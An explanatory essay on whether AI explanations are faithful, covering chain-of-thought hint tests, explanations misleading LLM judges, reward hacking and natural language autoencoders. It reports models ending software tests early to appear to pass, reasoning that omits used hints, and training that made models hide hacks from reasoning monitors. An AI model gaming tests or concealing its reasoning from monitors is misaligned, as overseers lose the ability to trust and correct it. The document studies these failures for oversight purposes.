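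*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested explanations that describe a model's answer through concepts people recognise. Some participants could also correct the concepts, after which the model answered again. Both the explanations and the corrections increased agreement between people and the model. Most groups also agreed more with the model's last answer than with its first, which could mean that people had moved the model towards their own view. If so, agreement would be even weaker evidence of whether the model was right to begin with.

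Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, report that participants correctly predicted an algorithm's behavior 85% of the time when it met three conditions, which the paper calls available, compact and aligned, and 54% of the time when it did not. Meeting only one or two of the conditions had no significant effect.

This is evidence against the view that complex models are always beyond people's understanding, since Selbst and Barocas propose predicting a model's output as the minimum test of understanding. However, this tests whether a model has been explained, not whether its rule is justified. A doctor who had read the pneumonia model could have predicted that it would lower the score of every patient with asthma, and the hospital would still have been wrong to send those patients home.

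## Language models that explain their own answers

In most of these experiments, the explanation came from the researchers or from a separate method such as LIME. A language model can write its own explanation, in the same fluent prose as its answer. If a bank asks a model whether to lend to someone, it may recommend refusing and add that the applicant's debts are high for their income. A loan officer could have written the same sentence, but the model may have responded to something else in the application, such as the postcode, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

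Some models give their reasons after the answer. Others, called reasoning models, first write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps leading to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that these self-explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, meaning that they convince people but may not reflect what the model computed. Developers train language models to produce coherent, helpful text. The models also tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often fit what the reader already believes.

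Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful, partly because the model writes them by the same process as the answers, without access to a record of how it reached those answers. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. An explanation may also convince some readers and not others, since someone without medical training may accept technical language in which a doctor would notice a mistake.

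### Adding a hint

A researcher can test a self-explanation by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. A bank could run the same test with a fact, changing only the postcode in a loan application to see whether the model's recommendation changes.

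| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | No fault found | The explanation left out something that mattered |
| Answer stays the same | The detail may not have mattered, or other reasons were enough | No fault found |

Researchers were already testing in 2023 whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount that Turpin and colleagues found models following biased hints that their reasoning never mentioned. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it had not depended on the missing or altered steps.

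Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

Researchers need to compare such percentages with a run without hints, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 80 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those cases, or 25%. When the researcher asks the same questions again without hints, the model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of them by chance. The hint therefore caused only about 50 of the 80 switches. If all 20 mentions were among those 50, the model mentioned the hint in 40% of the cases where the hint changed its answer.

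Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further problems with tests that change the input. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and a model may still label a review positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion. The explanation may have cited those words wrongly, or the model may have treated the damaged review as a different task. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of this kind don't suit self-explanations. That seems too strong for the hint test, since researchers can repeat runs and make harmless changes to the wording to measure how much the answers vary anyway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for checking whether measures of faithfulness are reliable.

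A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Naru News describes 2025 OpenAI research on a model that sometimes ended software tests early so that its work would appear to pass. A monitoring program given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given the model's reasoning caught 95%.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A language model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite 2026 studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people were often persuaded by models' explanations of their own incorrect answers. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness". A reader who knows the subject may notice the mistake, but people often ask language models about subjects they don't know.

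Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models, both in tests and during training. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations mislead grading models that can process both images and text. Their main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong.

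Fourteen models then judged the answers. Each saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct one, and labeled the proposed answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues counted the two "incorrect" labels as rejections. They changed only the text accompanying each answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all of this text. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including compliments and threats.

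| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written together with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The first column shows the *correct rejection rate* (CRR), and the second shows the *incorrect rejection rate* (IRR). A plain justification lowered the CRR by 12.7 percentage points, and reasoning written with the answer lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective. When a judge had called an unexplained answer "definitely incorrect", it still accepted the same answer 36 to 39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added.

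### More lenient or less able to tell

Judges with explanations rejected fewer right answers too, which partly made up for the wrong ones they let through. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. To separate a judge's ability from its leniency, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

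The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily, whether they are right or wrong.

The formulas give a d′ of about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications when applied to the averages in the table, while c falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each judge separately and found similar results. On average, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 with the three kinds of explanation, meaning the judges became more lenient, while d′, which measures how well they did the task, showed no clear change.

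GPT-5.4 mini could write a coherent explanation whether its answer was right or wrong, so seeing one gave a judge little reason to become more lenient.

Two control conditions suggest that the judges responded to whether the text supported the particular answer. Attaching a fixed paragraph about examining the image carefully, which fitted any question, made the judges slightly stricter. Attaching reasoning from a different question on a similar subject made all 14 judges stricter, and they rejected right answers 30.7 points more often. A judge would behave this way if it ignored the picture and checked only whether the text matched the answer.

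Explanations could sway the judges even though the images were helping them. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of the judges blank images, d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. The four conditions were no explanation and three kinds of explanation.

Persuasive explanations led the judges to accept more wrong answers even on questions they could usually answer correctly. Cai and colleagues chose 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, and had GPT-5.4 mini invent wrong answers to them. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

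In a separate test, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without explanations and 57.5% with them. The rate fell further, to 50.3%, when a red box marked the object that the wrong answer named. The box shows where the object is, but it doesn't make the answer right. Highlighting part of a photograph can similarly make a classifier's answer look better supported than it is.

These averages cover judges whose results varied a lot. The eight open-source judges rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly to moderately more. The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, but explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason first.

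Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer before judging, helped on average. But the instruction to be conservative raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point, so developers would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

### Training on the written reasoning

If a grader prefers answers with acceptable reasons, training can teach a model to write acceptable reasons. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Sometimes the model learns a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task, such as ending software tests early. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

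*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run in which a model's written reasoning could directly affect its score. The run was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

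If the 26% is roughly the increase in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This evidence comes from one small run, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

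In OpenAI's 2025 research, according to Naru News, penalising the reasoning reduced cheating but didn't stop it, and mentions of cheating disappeared from the reasoning. A penalty can therefore improve behaviour somewhat while making the remaining problems harder to find.

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody targets its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to hack during training. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing text very different from what it would have written before that training. In those runs, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. A likely reason is that the models would have described honest problem-solving before the training, so the penalty favoured such descriptions.

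Suppose a bank trains a language model on loan decisions and rewards explanations that mention income and debts but penalises any that mention a postcode. The model can earn the reward by writing about income and debts while its decisions still depend on the postcode. The training methods that moved an image model's highlighting onto the clothing similarly improved the explanation much more than the rule. To change the decisions, the bank has to base the reward on the decisions themselves, for example by penalising the model when changing only the postcode changes its recommendation.

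### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on its own explanation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a short English description.

It uses two modified copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original. Researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

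FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the reconstruction has an error of 3 and guessing the mean has an error of 10, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's systems reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. In their example, a description names words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, a researcher could delete the claim about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change, while the description would sound just as much like an explanation.

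In practice, the claim about purpose may change the reconstruction slightly. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score depends on how close the reconstruction comes to the activation, so a false claim can score well if its wording produces a close match. Anthropic's tests fit this account. When researchers deleted claims about the input text from descriptions, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although the reconstructions improved.

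The verbalizer writes in fluent English partly because of how it was trained. Developers first trained it on summaries written by Claude, then used a KL penalty to keep its style close to that of the summaries. Without such measures, the two copies could have developed a code that no person could read. Fluent descriptions are therefore no evidence that the model's internal activity resembles fluent thought.

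### Changing the state to test the description

Šekrst and Geld want a test that could show that a description is false and that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training. They take as their example an earlier experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis of the model's activity suggested that it first represented Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had not used its representation of the state to choose the capital, the answer should not have changed that way.

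The same approach can test a natural language autoencoder. A researcher edits one claim in the description, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two results to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description indicating that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

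If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score gives that claim no support. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can check whether the model then behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would label untested claims about purpose as hypotheses and separate them from the words that identify the state. They would also report how often the verbalizer's output contains made-up facts that can be checked, as a minimum estimate of how often the rest is wrong, and require stronger tests when a mistake would do more harm.

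Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest where people most want the tool, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. For example, descriptions of some Claude models suggested that the models were aware of being tested, though the models never mentioned it. Making the test prompts more realistic changed this signal as expected, so some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way, so this experiment could not test a description that called the state a belief.

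Their own proposal can only partly solve this. Changing the state can show how that state affects the model's behaviour, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model. But it can distinguish a belief from a reaction to artificial prompts only if the two would lead to different behaviour in a situation that researchers can set up.

### Which checks could refute an account

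Each check can refute a different claim, so the choice depends on what the explanation asserts.

| Claim | Check | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation includes everything important | Add a hint or change an unmentioned fact | The answer changes and the explanation still doesn't mention it |
| A stated fact mattered | Change that fact | The answer stays the same, with no other sufficient reason |
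| The answer depended on the written steps | Cut the steps short or put errors in them | The answer stays the same |
| An internal state has a certain effect | Suppress or replace the state | The model doesn't behave as predicted |

The table doesn't include a reader's or a judge model's opinion of the text. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that a second language model may be a poor substitute for these checks, at least if it reads the explanation before settling on an answer.

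A model could pass all four checks and still follow a bad rule. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and the model writes that a patient's asthma lowers the risk of death. Researchers delete asthma from the record, and the predicted risk rises, as the explanation implies. They suppress the internal state that represents asthma and get the same result. The explanation is faithful, but sending the patient home would be dangerous.

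An unfaithful explanation can also contain a good argument. If a model suggests pneumonia and cites a shadow on the X-ray and a high white-cell count, a doctor can check both and decide whether they support the diagnosis, regardless of how the model reached it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that language models set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strict when the reader can check every step.

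However, checking the argument justifies only the case at hand. A bank might review thousands of refusals and find that the model gave an accurate, sensible reason for each one, citing the applicant's high debts every time. The model could still be accepting people with equally high debts who live in other postcodes. The bank would find this only by comparing decisions on similar applicants, which does not require reading the explanations.
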